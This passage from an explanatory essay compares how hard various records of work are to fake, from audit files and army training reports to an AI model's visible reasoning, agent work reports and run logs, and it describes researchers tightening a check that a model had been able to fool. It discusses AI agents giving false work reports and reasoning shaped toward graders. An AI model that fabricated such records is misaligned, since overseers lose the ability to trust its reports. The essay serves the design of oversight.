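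The researchers changed one line so that each logged sentence could account for only one sentence in the record. They told the model about the change, and it failed in all 50 new attempts. However, the stricter rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from another program, while the old rule had flagged none.

Some safeguards work only while their details are secret. Apple, for example, keeps the workings of one of its fraud checks private because a forger who understood it could design images to pass. Hash functions work even though they are public, and a trainer who knows exactly how *SciCheck*'s random draw works still can't predict which segments it will choose.

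A record of work is hard to stage when faking it takes at least as much effort as doing the work. Many checks, such as keystroke timing, don't meet this standard. But the Indonesian villages in Olken's study knew that auditors were coming, and less money went missing. Hiding missing gravel from an engineer who digs for it may be harder than putting the gravel in. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) applies the same standard to AI training by considering forgers who try to produce a convincing record with less effort than honest training takes.

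Even a good check can push cheating elsewhere. If villagers know that engineers measure only rock and gravel, they can overcharge for something else. An inspector can vary what she measures, but each extra measurement costs money and takes honest people's time.

### The records compared

The last column below shows how hard each record is to stage for someone who hasn't done the work, or hasn't done it as described. That difficulty can change quickly, as it did for time-lapses when software became able to generate drawing sequences.

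| Record | Who writes it | When | Does the writer know what the reader wants? | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory notebook | The researcher, partly from instrument printouts | During the experiment or long afterwards | Often not, until someone questions the work | Inventing plausible data, which may fail if others repeat the experiment |
| Audit file | The auditors under inspection | During the audit, or later if staff backdate papers | Yes | Writing a few documents and relying on colleagues to keep quiet |
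| Army training report | The unit that has to do the training | Weekly or quarterly, sometimes before the events | Yes | Filling in a number or a date |
| Exam recording | Proctoring software | During the exam | Yes, in general terms | Keeping help out of the camera's view |
| Time-lapse of a drawing | The artist | During the drawing, or afterwards with a generator | Yes | Minutes of computing |
| Livestream with surprise requests | The artist, in front of viewers | Live | Only partly | Enough skill to draw on demand, or help hidden off camera |
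| Document version history | A word processor | While someone types | Yes, if someone has asked for it | Retyping the text and perhaps inventing revisions |
| Visible reasoning | The AI model | Before the answer | Training may have favoured what graders like | No extra work, because the model writes it anyway |
| Agent's work report | The AI agent | After the task | Usually, from the instructions | One false sentence |
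| Run log | Software controlled by whoever runs the agent | During the task | Sometimes | Pointless commands by the agent, or edits by the company |
| Trace held by someone else | A bank, mail server or model provider | As the event reaches it | Usually not | Breaking into the other party's records or getting its help |
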